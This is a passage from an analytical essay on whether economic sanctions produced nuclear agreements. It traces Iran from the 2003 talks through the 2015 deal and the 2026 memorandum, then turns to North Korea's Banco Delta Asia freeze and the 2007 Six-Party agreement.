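In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme mainly in return for relief from economic sanctions, whereas the Soviet Union had given up missiles in return for the United States giving up missiles of its own. The sanctions on Iran had become much heavier a few years before the deal, so it is an obvious case to cite for the view that economic pressure can win arms limits.

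The dispute was mostly about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a few per cent fuels power stations, and at around 90% it can be used to make a bomb. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a country that enriches uranium for its own fuel is already part of the way to a weapon.

### Offers that failed, 2003–2010

In August 2002 satellite images exposed an enrichment plant that Iran had hidden at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment the next year and negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, which offered better trade. But the United States stayed out of the talks, and President Bush wanted Iran to have no enrichment at all. Iran rejected the Europeans' last offer in August 2005 and soon resumed its nuclear work.

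The two sides disagreed on what the dispute was about. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) explains that the Western powers saw it as a matter of compliance. Iran had broken the rules on disclosing its nuclear work and the Security Council had ordered it to stop enriching uranium, so they thought the pressure should continue until it stopped. Iranian officials presented the dispute as a matter of fairness.

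In June 2006 the United States joined the three European countries, Russia and China in a new offer. The offer left open the possibility that Iran could eventually enrich uranium on its own soil, but Iran had to suspend enrichment first, and Washington refused to discuss security assurances. Iran rejected the offer, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

President Obama dropped the preconditions in 2009 and wrote twice to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who answered the first letter but ignored a request for direct talks. In October negotiators drafted a swap in which Iran would send low-enriched uranium abroad and receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was interested but backed out when critics at home called him weak. By then a second secret enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, had also become public. Brazil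 and Turkey signed a declaration with Iran in May 2010 to revive diplomacy, but the Security Council imposed new sanctions three weeks later.

Obama's offers may still have mattered through their effect on other governments. William Burns, the American diplomat who later led the secret talks with Iran, said in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016) that Washington's willingness to engage had helped build international solidarity, which made the sanctions far more effective.

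### How the sanctions worked

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 on 9 June 2010 by 12 votes to 2, with Russia and China in favour and Brazil and Turkey against. Its mandatory measures fell mainly on people and companies in the nuclear and missile programmes, Crail reported for the Arms Control Association, while it called on governments to do more about banks and shipping. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet on the new UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* (2010) that the measures were meant to persuade Iran that a peaceful settlement was in its interest, so Washington at least presented them as sanctions rather than denial. The resolution also linked Iran's oil revenue to its nuclear work, and Pauly thinks this wording made the later European oil embargo possible.

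The United States had banned nearly all its own trade with Iran in the 1990s and had little left to withhold. It therefore threatened foreign companies that still dealt with Iran, a practice known as secondary sanctions. From July 2010, American laws increasingly made foreign banks choose between the American market and Iran's main banks, eventually including its central bank. Most large banks readily chose the American market. A law of August 2012 kept Iran's oil revenue in escrow accounts abroad, so Iran could sell oil but not use the money freely. Another law, in January 2013, targeted shipping and insurance.

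The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and froze the central bank's European assets. In March it also cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Without SWIFT, a bank has great difficulty moving money across borders. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, insurers interpreted European rules as barring them from covering any refinery that processed Iranian crude, which mostly affected South Korea and India.

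### How much damage did they do?

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Crude oil exports | From 2.5 million barrels a day to about 1.25 million by March 2013 |
| Total exports | From $145 billion in 2011–12 to $98 billion in 2012–13 |
| Value of the currency, the rial | Down 56% from 2012 to 2014 |
| Inflation | Reached 40% |
| Output (GDP) | Down 9% from 2012 to 2014 |

The oil figures come from Katzman's *Iran Sanctions* (2013), a report for the US Congress that he updated several times a year. The other figures come from Pauly.

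Sanctions caused only part of this. Iranian oil production had already slipped in 2011, mainly because the fields were ageing, and Pauly notes that economic mismanagement made the sanctions' effects worse. In 2015 analysts estimated that the economy was 10–15% smaller than it would have been without sanctions, assuming that its pre-2012 growth would have continued. Their estimate may be too high because it includes losses from anything else that went wrong afterwards, including bad policy.

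The loss of oil exports is the easiest part of Iran's economic damage to attribute to sanctions. Exports halved just as Europe stopped buying and Asian refiners ran into trouble with insurance. When the sanctions were lifted in 2016, the economy grew by 13.4%, largely because oil and gas recovered. Inflation and the fall of the rial are harder to attribute, since sanctions cut Iran's supply of foreign currency while its own government's policies also affected prices. The cause matters for bargaining because lifting sanctions through a deal with Washington wouldn't fix economic mismanagement in Iran.

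### The secret channel through Oman

Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's foreign minister from 2010 to 2013, described how the talks began in an August 2015 newspaper interview translated by MEMRI, an American institute. An Omani official passed on a handwritten note saying that the Americans wanted to negotiate, and Salehi ignored it. When a second message came, he tested the Americans by sending back four demands, including recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium. The reply was encouraging, so he asked the Omanis for an official letter and took it to Khamenei.

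According to Salehi, Khamenei said, "We cannot trust the Americans." But he allowed talks, as long as they covered only the nuclear issue and did not become negotiation for its own sake. Al-Monitor's *Inside the secret US-Iran diplomacy that sealed nuke deal* (2015) dates his permission to as early as 2011.

American and Iranian officials met in Oman in the summer of 2012. Salehi recalls Burns leading the Americans, but American sources told Al-Monitor that more junior officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, handled the preparatory meetings and that Burns took over in March 2013. Burns gives the same account. Disagreements in Tehran and the American election delayed the second round. Burns found that the Iranians he met that March were cautious and had no authority to do more than explore. Khamenei's office then halted the talks until Iran had held its election in June.

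Hassan Rouhani won that election after promising to seek relief from sanctions. He knew nothing of the secret talks until Salehi told him, and he could hardly believe it. The talks moved quickly once he took office in August. In October Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, came home with a draft interim agreement, and Iran and the six powers announced the final version on 24 November.

### What the two sides agreed

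| | Interim agreement, November 2013 | Final agreement, July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | At most 5% | At most 3.67% |
| Enriched uranium | Iran dilutes its 20% material | Iran ships out nearly all its stock |
| Centrifuges | Iran installs no new ones | Iran uninstalls two-thirds |
| Reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium | Iran makes no further advances, does not start it up and sends no fuel or heavy water there | Iran changes the design of its core |
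| Inspection | More intrusive than before | Extends to uranium mills and the supply chain |
| Relief | Access to $7 billion in frozen assets | An end to nuclear-related sanctions |

The interim agreement mostly stopped the programme from growing while the parties negotiated. The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time (the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb). In March 2015, Burns put this at two or three months. The negotiators aimed for a year, which Pauly explains was supposed to give the United States enough time to detect an Iranian dash for a bomb and destroy the facilities.

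The relief left many American sanctions in place, including those over terrorism and human rights. Iran kept its enrichment industry, on a smaller scale and under close watch.

### Did sanctions force Iran to yield?

Obama's 2009 offer to Iran suggests that a friendlier approach was not enough on its own. He offered talks without preconditions while the sanctions were still bearable, and Iran gave him almost nothing. Four years later, Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had both fallen by half, and it was negotiating seriously. Salehi says he pursued the talks partly because ordinary Iranians were suffering. His account is more persuasive than the same claim from an American official would be, because Iranian officials usually prefer not to credit American pressure.

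But if Khamenei gave his permission in 2011, he did so before the European oil embargo and the exclusion from SWIFT. In that case, the harshest sanctions can't explain why Iran first agreed to talk, although they may explain why it later settled. Lighter sanctions were already hurting Iran in 2011, and it could presumably see that more were likely.

Katzman's reports show how easily an outcome can influence the explanation for it. On 13 June 2013, Katzman wrote that sanctions had harmed Iran's economy, but not enough to compel its leaders to compromise, and that their effects might even be fading as Iran adapted. On 4 December, Katzman wrote that sanctions had harmed the economy enough that Iran's leaders accepted the interim deal. The economic damage had not changed nearly enough in six months to explain the new conclusion, but Iranians had elected Rouhani the day after the June report,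 and Washington had offered to accept some enrichment.

Katzman regarded Rouhani's election as a sign of public pressure for sanctions relief, so sanctions may have helped bring him to power. His arrival clearly sped up the talks. According to Salehi, the president, the foreign minister and the Supreme National Security Council finally agreed. Still, the change of president explains less here than the change of leader did in the Soviet case, because Khamenei made the final decisions both before and after the election and had approved the secret channel while Ahmadinejad was president.

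Iran faced military pressure as well. The United States deployed aircraft to the region and made known that it had a bomb that could threaten the buried plant at Fordow. Israel came close to attacking in 2010, and its debate about an attack peaked in late 2011 and early 2012. Pauly argues that Iran came to the negotiating table only after that danger had passed, whereas fear of an attack should have moved it earlier. The concessions did come later, but Khamenei may have authorised the talks themselves when an Israeli attack looked most likely.

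### Did accepting enrichment unlock the deal?

By 2013 Iran had mastered enrichment and had many more centrifuges than during the European talks. In *‘You Can’t Bomb It Away’* (Burns and Glasser, 2015), Burns says he understood the argument for allowing no enrichment at all, but that the "train left the station." Iranians had the know-how, and no agreement or air strike could remove it.

Salehi says that his delegation told the Americans at the second meeting, in March 2013, that the bilateral talks could not continue unless they recognised Iranian enrichment. Afterwards Sultan Qaboos of Oman wrote to Ahmadinejad that the American representative had done so. Pauly dates the American offer to August and describes it more narrowly, as a willingness to consider very limited enrichment under tight monitoring. The sultan wanted the talks to succeed and may have presented a hint as a promise. In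 both accounts, the United States softened its position on enrichment before Iran accepted any new limits.

Richard Nephew, who helped run sanctions policy at the State Department, told Pauly that this concession mattered less than people think. He argued that Iran had known since at least 2008 that a final settlement would let it enrich uranium, and that this changed nothing for five years. Pauly largely agrees, noting that the 2006 offer already contained the idea.

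In 2006, however, Iran would have had to stop its centrifuges first and wait for the six powers to decide when it could restart them. The interim agreement of 2013 let it keep enriching throughout. This difference would matter a great deal to a government that expects to be cheated, because suspension meant giving up its main bargaining asset before it got anything lasting in return. Nephew shows that a distant promise of enrichment didn't produce a deal, but Iran still might not have signed without the more immediate concession it got in 2013.

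Both men have reasons to tell the story as they do. Salehi could present the talks as a victory for Iran's rights, and Nephew had helped design the sanctions. But Burns, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate an American concession, also thought a deal with no enrichment was unattainable.

### Making the promise of relief believable

Iran had good reason to doubt that sanctions would end. Successive American governments had imposed them over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as the nuclear programme, and many served several purposes. Sherman called them a "very tangled mess". Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, complained during the talks that the United States was "obsessed with sanctions". In April 2015 Khamenei warned his officials that once the other side had got what it wanted, "they will laugh at you."

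Pauly argues that Washington reduced these doubts by separating the nuclear issue from the others. This was hard to do. The United States had sanctioned Iran's central bank partly for money laundering, so lifting only the "nuclear" sanctions could have left the bank cut off. The negotiators kept the money-laundering label but agreed to unfreeze the bank's foreign assets and reconnect it to SWIFT. They also wrote a new Security Council resolution, because the old ones had punished Iran for missiles and nuclear work together. The JCPOA barred the parties from reimposing the same sanctions on other grounds, and its annexes listed who would get relief.

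Congress was a greater threat to the deal. Only Congress could repeal most of the American sanctions, and it wouldn't, so Obama had to suspend them with waivers that he renewed periodically. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a later president could cancel the agreement "by the stroke of a pen". The administration then negotiated a law that gave Congress a fixed period to reject the deal, which would otherwise stand. Obama could veto a rejection, and opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The law passed in May, two months before the final agreement. Colin Kahl, an adviser to Vice President Biden, recalled telling the Iranians that the administration had written it "to be able to have the votes".

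The third assurance concerned Iran's past work on a bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had described in detail in 2011. The Americans didn't insist on a full confession. "We knew that they knew we knew," Sullivan said. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive. Pauly compared the published documents with the agency's earlier reports and found that the documents mostly added detail. This supports the claim that Iran risked little by conceding. There is no public evidence, though, that the Americans showed the Iranians what they knew, as they had with Libya.

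Pauly's evidence about what reassured Tehran comes largely from American negotiators, who were defending their own work. Much of the reassurance also came in 2015, so it can help explain the final agreement but not the interim one. In 2013 Iran had less evidence to reassure it, namely that the talks dealt only with the nuclear issue and that the United States was finally negotiating in person. The interim deal let both sides test each other with smaller, reversible steps. Burns thought that going straight to a comprehensive agreement would probably have been impossible, and that a year and a half of mutual compliance laid the foundation for it.

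Even so, sanctions relief was hard to deliver. Foreign banks had paid billions of dollars in American fines and were slow to return to Iran. Nephew regretted that Washington had encouraged the belief that the Revolutionary Guards, a military force that remained under sanctions, were behind every part of the economy. That belief had made the sanctions more severe, and it persisted after they were eased.

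### What changed between 2010 and 2013?

Under the compliance inequality, a target concedes when the reward plus the sanctions relief it expects is worth more than what it must give up. Between 2010 and 2013, the cost of sanctions to Iran rose steeply. Iran also had to give up less, because the United States stopped asking it to end all enrichment. Iran probably became more confident that compliance would bring relief too, but this change was smaller and came mostly after 2013.

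The third reading, that the deal needed both sanctions and the enrichment concession, fits this record best. Heavy sanctions had not produced an agreement by the spring of 2013, while the American position on enrichment was still unsettled. The offers of 2006 and 2009 failed when sanctions were lighter. The evidence that the concession was necessary is stronger, because Iranian and American participants both say a deal without enrichment was unattainable. It is less certain that heavy sanctions were necessary, because before 2010 nobody had offered Iran a lasting settlement under which it could keep enriching from the start. A generous offer in 2005, when Iran had far fewer centrifuges, might have won tighter limits in exchange for smaller concessions.

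The sanctions also had to look likely to last if Iran refused a deal. Russia and China kept cooperating, even after the United States and Russia fell out over Ukraine in 2014, and China accepted a cut in its imports of Iranian oil. Burns believed this coalition would have collapsed if the United States had walked away from the agreement in 2015. The United States therefore also had a reason to settle while the pressure held. Iran accepted sanctions relief that depended on waivers, which a later US president could decline to renew.

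## Why has heavier pressure on Iran since 2018 not produced a lasting deal?

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the nuclear deal, and he stopped renewing the sanctions waivers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including that Iran stop enriching uranium, halt work on missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, withdraw from Syria and end its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. In return he offered normal diplomatic relations and an end to sanctions.

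The administration called this policy "maximum pressure". In the bargaining model, it made refusal more damaging to Iran, but the administration also demanded much larger concessions, and a president had just shown that the United States could withdraw sanctions relief while Iran was complying. With relief so uncertain, heavier sanctions could give Iran less reason to concede than lighter ones had.

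Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them step by step. Trump left office in January 2021 without a new deal.

### The failed return, 2021–22

President Biden wanted to restore the 2015 terms, and Iran said it did too. Talks began in Vienna in April 2021. Other diplomats carried messages between the two sides because Iran refused to meet the Americans directly. Negotiators had nearly finished a text by March 2022, but the two governments never agreed on it.

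Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again. Biden couldn't give one, because he didn't have the support of two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty requires, and a president can leave a treaty too, as Trump had done with the INF Treaty. Iran also asked the United States to take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organisations, but Biden refused.

These talks are probably the best evidence that the 2018 withdrawal made a deal harder, because Washington was asking for roughly what Iran had accepted in 2015 and most of the sanctions were still in place. But by then Iran had also elected a more hardline president, found ways to sell oil to China, and advanced its enrichment so far that it would have to give up more to go back. Some of these changes would have complicated the talks even if Tehran had trusted Washington.

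### Bombing and restored UN sanctions, 2025

Trump revived maximum pressure when he returned to office in 2025 and wrote to Ali Khamenei to propose talks. The two governments were still negotiating when Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites on 13 June. The United States also bombed nuclear facilities, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

The strikes had some success as denial, since they damaged the programme without needing Iran's consent. But they also made it harder to negotiate limits on what remained, because Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. A new deal would have to cover uranium that outsiders could no longer account for.

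In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany completed the "snapback", a procedure from the 2015 settlement that let a party restore the old United Nations sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto. Iran's currency weakened further and collapsed in December. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, called the collapse the "grand culmination" of the strategy. Iranians protested in large numbers, and security forces killed thousands of them.

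Iran was negotiating with the United States again in February 2026, while Washington assembled its largest force in the region since 2003. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. Nobody can know what the talks would have produced, but this was the second time in nine months that Iran had been attacked while negotiating.

### The war and the June 2026 memorandum

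Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and closing the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Trump demanded "unconditional surrender" on 6 March. Later that month Washington proposed a plan that would have ended Iran's nuclear programme and limited its missiles and its support for armed groups. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the US navy blockaded Iran's ports.

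On 14 June the two governments agreed on a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Tampa Bay 28's *US releases official agreement with Iran. Read the 14-point text*, a CNN report, prints it in full. Its main terms were:

| | To begin at once | To settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Iran lets merchant ships through the strait, without charge for 60 days; the United States lifts its blockade within 30 days | How Iran and Oman will administer the strait |
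| Sanctions | The United States waives sanctions on Iranian oil and adds no new ones | An end to all sanctions, on an agreed schedule |
| Uranium | Iran keeps its nuclear programme as it is | Iran at least dilutes its enriched uranium, on site and under IAEA supervision; the two sides discuss future enrichment |
| Money | The United States releases frozen Iranian funds, by a procedure still to be agreed | A reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion |

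Dilution means mixing highly enriched uranium with a lower grade until it is no longer suitable for a bomb. Iran accepted it as a minimum, but the two sides still had to agree on how and when to do it.

The American promise to end sanctions was just as incomplete. "It commits us to quite literally nothing," a senior official told reporters, according to JNS's *Senior US official reveals text of Iran MOU for first time*. He meant that sanctions would end only if Iran acted on the nuclear issue. Although the remark probably helped calm critics in Washington, Iranian officials could also read it.

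### How the memorandum broke down

The two sides exchanged strikes in late June and then agreed to resume the ceasefire. On 6 July Trump's advisers told him Iran had hit three ships within hours as they tried to use a southern route through the strait. An Iranian diplomat said the United States had broken the agreement by setting up a shipping lane without Tehran's consent. As Hindustan Times' *Inside Trump’s Oval Office Decision to Ditch the Iran Ceasefire* points out, the memorandum promised free passage but didn't make clear who would control and police it.

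Trump cancelled the licence for Iranian oil sales, which was due to run until 21 August, and ordered strikes on Iran. On 8 July he said the ceasefire was "over". An American official told the news agency AFP that the memorandum had been "entirely performance-based", while Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, listed the renewed oil sanctions among "major" American breaches. Khaleej Times' *Ceasefire 'over'* (2026) reported both remarks.

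Cancelling the licence was a much less clear case of a broken American promise than the 2018 withdrawal. If Iran broke the terms by firing on the ships, the cancellation was the proper use of a conditional sanction. It also reminded Tehran how quickly a president can take back relief that depends on a licence. The memorandum had lasted about three weeks, and Iran never had to start dilution because that was left to the final deal.

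### The blockade and Iran's two-day proposal

The United States reimposed the blockade on 14 July, according to Báo Mới's *Tổng thống Mỹ tuyên bố không còn tìm kiếm thỏa thuận*, a Vietnamese report based on Al Jazeera. By mid-August the talks had stalled, and an Iranian official told Reuters that Iran was moving to a "fully offensive" policy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

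In September Iran offered, through Qatar, to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within seven days, but Trump rejected the plan. Edwards (2026) reported in *Why Trump rejected Iran's Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open* that in return Tehran wanted an end to the blockade, easier oil sanctions and its frozen money. Reuters reported in October that talks had stalled, and that Iran's security chief
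blamed this on Washington not having answered all seven of Iran's conditions (*Iran urges US to accept proposal to reopen Strait of Hormuz*, Al-Monitor, 2026).

Iran later cut the timetable to two days. The United States would carry out its commitments on the first day, including lifting its most recent sanctions, and Iran would open the strait and begin negotiations on the second. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi described this sequence in Xinhua's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S* (2026) and added that the seven conditions still had to be met. He has also argued that the demands are not new and that "many of them bear Mr. Trump's signature", a remark the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg took from an Iranian news agency.

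Iran also wants protection against another attack. Foreign Minister Araghchi asked for a deal that would prevent a return to war, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran FM outlines proposal to US* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) reported that he wanted guarantees that Washington was serious before going further, and would not let the enriched uranium leave Iran.

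A guarantee against war would be hard to make credible because Israel could attack too. At the end of November the Associated Press reported that Israel had been close to striking Iran and that the Trump administration had talked Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu out of it. His office called the story "fake news", according to Asharq Al-Awsat. If the report is right, Washington can restrain Israel when it wants to, but Iran would have to trust Washington to keep doing so.

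On 1 December Trump said, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape or form." The same day, Ghalibaf warned that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody else would, IBTimes UK reported in *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Qatar said it was still passing messages. On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled out concessions over the strait, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

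If Trump meant his statement literally, the blockade has become economic warfare, because Iran can no longer end it by making a deal. But he may have been bargaining. Five days earlier, he had told American troops that he was giving Iran "every chance to make a deal", Israel National News reported in *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*.

### Did pressure extract the June terms?

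The timing supports those who think so. Iran agreed to the memorandum two months after the blockade began, and accepted in writing that it would at least dilute its most dangerous uranium. It would also refrain from enriching any more until there was a final deal, an Iranian official told Reuters in Geo News' *Iran says draft US deal includes oil sanctions waiver, nuclear limits* (2026). Neither maximum pressure in Trump's first term nor Biden's diplomacy had achieved this. (The pause in enrichment may have cost Iran little, because bombing had already damaged its plants.)

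However, much of the memorandum only reversed the effects of the war, since before 28 February the strait was open and Iran's ports were not under blockade. In the rest of it, Iran offered nuclear restraint, most of it still to be negotiated, in return for oil waivers, frozen funds, help with reconstruction and the prospect of an end to all sanctions. The United States had also lowered its demands since March. The memorandum did not mention missiles and left future enrichment undecided. As in 2013, an agreement came after the United States asked for less, so pressure alone does not explain it.

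Washington was under pressure as well. *Trump Says US Ceasefire With Iran Is ‘Over’ After Strikes* (Lowenkron, Sullivan and Subramanian, 2026) reports that oil had peaked near $125 a barrel in late April and that Trump's approval ratings were close to record lows a few months before congressional elections. Iran's closure of the strait may therefore have won concessions from the United States, as the blockade did from Iran.

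### Did broken promises raise the price?

The order in which Iran wants things done suggests that they did. Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed centrifuges and shipped out uranium before it received most of the sanctions relief. Under the 2026 memorandum, talks on the uranium would start only after the United States had begun to lift the blockade, waive oil sanctions and release funds, while Iran began to reopen the strait. By the autumn, Iran wanted the United States to act first even on the strait.

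This is how a target would be expected to behave if it had come to doubt that a concession would bring relief. Being attacked twice during negotiations would add to that doubt, because it suggests that talking offers no protection.

But a government that thought time was on its side might make the same demands. In November a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards predicted that the cost of the blockade and military fatigue would drive the Americans out of the region. Public boasts are weak evidence of what Iran's leaders believe, but if they do believe this, a deal is blocked partly by their doubts about American resolve, and better assurances alone wouldn't produce one.

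### How to tell the explanations apart

| Evidence | If pressure is what moves Iran | If mistrust is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's offers in February 2026 | It refused to dilute its uranium before the war | It had already offered something similar, in return for early relief |
| Its terms as the blockade does more damage | It drops some of its seven conditions | It keeps them, or wants more in advance |
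| Its response to relief that Washington can't easily take back | It takes the relief and concedes little | It makes concessions soon afterwards |
| Its leaders' private discussions | They worry mainly about how long the economy can last | They worry mainly about another withdrawal or attack |

Only the second row has much public evidence so far, and it slightly favours mistrust. In October Iran's consumer prices were 88.7% higher than a year earlier, more than twice the inflation rate that preceded the 2015 deal. By then the American military estimated that Iran had lost as much as $25 billion in oil income. Iran's hold on its neighbours' trade was also weakening. IBTimes UK put Gulf oil exports in November at about 80% of their pre-war level, with about two-thirds passing through the strait in American-protected convoys. Yet Iran shortened its timetable without publicly dropping any of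 its conditions. But the renewed blockade had lasted less than five months by early December, and Iran may take longer to give way.

The comparison with 2015 is also limited because by 2026 the pressure was war. A government fighting for survival may accept terms it would have refused under sanctions alone, or refuse terms it would have accepted. The war also changed what the two sides were bargaining over. By the autumn of 2026 they had postponed the question of the uranium and were arguing mostly about how to reopen a strait that had been open before the war. The period from 2018 to early 2025 is a fairer test of sanctions, and they produced no new agreement in that time.

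## Did freezing North Korean money in Macau lead to the 2007 agreement?

In September 2005 the United States badly damaged North Korea's finances by publishing a notice about one small bank in Macau. The sanctions that preceded the 2015 Iran deal, by contrast, took years to build and needed the cooperation of dozens of governments. Seventeen months after the notice, North Korea agreed to shut down its main nuclear complex. Former officials and other observers still disagree about whether the notice hastened or delayed the agreement.

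### How the freeze worked

Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets the US Treasury declare a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for that bank. Foreign banks use these accounts to make payments in dollars.

On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury declared Banco Delta Asia, a bank in the Chinese gambling centre of Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". Its announcement, *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern*, accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for over 20 years and of taking counterfeit dollars from them. The bank had eight branches, one of them in a casino, and only about $35 million in equity, according to the legal notice from the Treasury's financial crimes office (FinCEN), *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial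 Institution* (2005).

At that point the Treasury had only proposed to cut the bank off, and it did not finalize the ban for another 18 months. The damage came from how others reacted. Customers withdrew $133 million, almost a third of the bank's deposits, according to Tracey's *Using the Patriot Act to Turn North Korea’s Dirty Money* (2009). Macau's authorities feared for their own access to international markets, so they replaced the bank's managers and froze about $25 million linked to North Korea. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority alerted every bank it supervised the day after the announcement, and the Superintendency of Banks of Panama issued a warning in December. Banks around the world dropped North Korean customers, whose business was worth far less to them than access to dollars.

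In *The Impact of U.S. Policy on North Korean Illicit Activities* (2007), David Asher, who had coordinated the State Department's work against North Korean crime, explained why such a small sum mattered. Macau had been a centre for North Korea's arms sales and for managing the fortune of its leader, Kim Jong Il, and losing access to other banks did much more harm than the frozen accounts. Tracey, a retired American army officer, adds that the money helped support the small elite on whom Kim depended. Broad trade sanctions, by contrast, had mostly hurt people with no say in nuclear policy.

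The North Korean negotiator, Kim Gye Gwan, compared money to blood, saying that the heart stops if the flow is blocked. A Japanese delegate who heard him thought North Korea had shown its true weakness for the first time.

### From a joint statement to a nuclear test

The Treasury acted in the middle of the Six-Party Talks, which the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas had begun in 2003 to end North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. On 19 September 2005, four days after the Treasury's announcement, the six governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The other five offered energy aid, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea. The statement, published in *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China* (2005), set no timetable beyond another round of talks in November.

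Asher notes that some people credit the action against the bank with getting North Korea to accept this statement. But the action came only four days before the statement, which is very little time for it to have had that effect. The negotiators had been working on the text since July, and most foreign banks had barely begun to react.

In November the North Korean delegation talked about almost nothing but the bank. North Korea then boycotted the talks and said it would not return until the United States dropped the penalties. *US Officials Brief North Koreans on Financial Penalties* (2006) reports that American officials insisted the penalties were unrelated to the nuclear talks. If that was true, North Korea couldn't end them by making nuclear concessions. In that case, *q* was as high as *r* in the bargaining model, so even very painful penalties gave North Korea no reason to concede.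 It launched a long-range missile in July 2006 and tested a nuclear device on 9 October.

Within a month of the test, North Korea agreed to return to the talks, after Washington had offered to discuss the bank separately. But the December round failed too. Kerr reports in *No Progress at North Korea Talks* that the United States offered North Korea a written security guarantee and economic aid if it froze its reactor, declared its nuclear programmes and then dismantled its facilities. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said the North Koreans had strict instructions not to discuss their nuclear programme officially until the two sides had settled the bank dispute.

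### The agreement of February 2007

Hill and Kim Gye Gwan met in Berlin in January 2007 without the other four delegations. On 13 February the six governments announced an agreement in Beijing. The World and Japan Database's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) gives its terms, which came in two phases:

| | First 60 days | Next phase |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Shuts down and seals the Yongbyon nuclear complex, readmits international inspectors and discusses a list of its nuclear programmes | Declares all its nuclear programmes and disables its nuclear facilities |
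| The other five | Begin deliveries of 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil; the United States starts removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism | Provide aid worth up to another 950,000 tons of fuel oil |

To get the 2007 agreement, the United States promised to resolve the dispute over Banco Delta Asia within 30 days, according to Kerr's *North Korea Talks Stalled by Banking Dispute*. The written agreement contains nothing about the bank.

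### Four months to return $25 million

On 14 March the Treasury made its ban on the bank final. The Washington Times (2007) reported that this step could allow North Korea to recover its funds, presumably because the Treasury had finished its investigation and Macau could now decide what to do with the accounts. Five days later an American official announced that the money would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing. North Korea promised to spend it on humanitarian and educational purposes.

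But no reputable bank wanted to handle the money. McGlynn argued in *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea's Frozen Funds and US Undermining* that Banco Delta Asia was willing to send it to any bank that would accept it, but that accepting it risked angering Washington. North Korea refused to discuss anything else until the money arrived, and it missed the 14 April deadline for shutting down Yongbyon. Nautilus Institute's *Behind the Blacklisting of Banco Delta Asia* reported that by May the State Department was asking Wachovia, an American bank, to carry out the transfer.

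The two governments finally moved the money in June through the central banks of Macau and Russia, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a private bank in Vladivostok. The Federal Reserve took part even though the Treasury had just barred the Macau bank that held the money from the American financial system. North Korea invited the inspectors back that month and shut down Yongbyon in July.

In October 2007 North Korea agreed to disable three key facilities at Yongbyon by the end of the year. It delivered a declaration of its nuclear programmes in June 2008, about six months late, and that October the United States took it off the terrorism list. But the six governments could not agree on how inspectors would check the declaration, and North Korea refused to commit to letting inspectors take samples. The last round of talks ended in December 2008 without a deal on verification.

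### Was the freeze leverage or an obstacle?

Some officials behind the financial campaign think it gave Washington leverage over North Korea that it should have kept. Asher (2011), in *Financial Hardball*, told Congress that in 2005–2006 the United States had the regime's finances "in a vice" and should have increased the pressure. Juan Zarate, a former Treasury official, made the campaign the centrepiece of his book *Treasury's War*, according to Business Standard's *Missiles for a financial battlefield*.

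The journalist Mike Chinoy and the former American envoy Charles Pritchard take the opposite view, that the freeze stalled the talks and the promise to lift it restarted them. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, also said in December 2006 that the American action had obstructed the process.

The two views predict different things at some points and the same thing at others:

| Period | If the freeze was useful leverage | If it was an obstacle | What happened |
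|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2005 to October 2006: heavy pressure, no relief on offer | North Korea softens as more banks drop it | Talks stop | Talks stopped, and North Korea tested a missile and a bomb |
| January to February 2007: the United States offers to settle the matter | North Korea trades a nuclear concession for its money | Talks restart | North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon |
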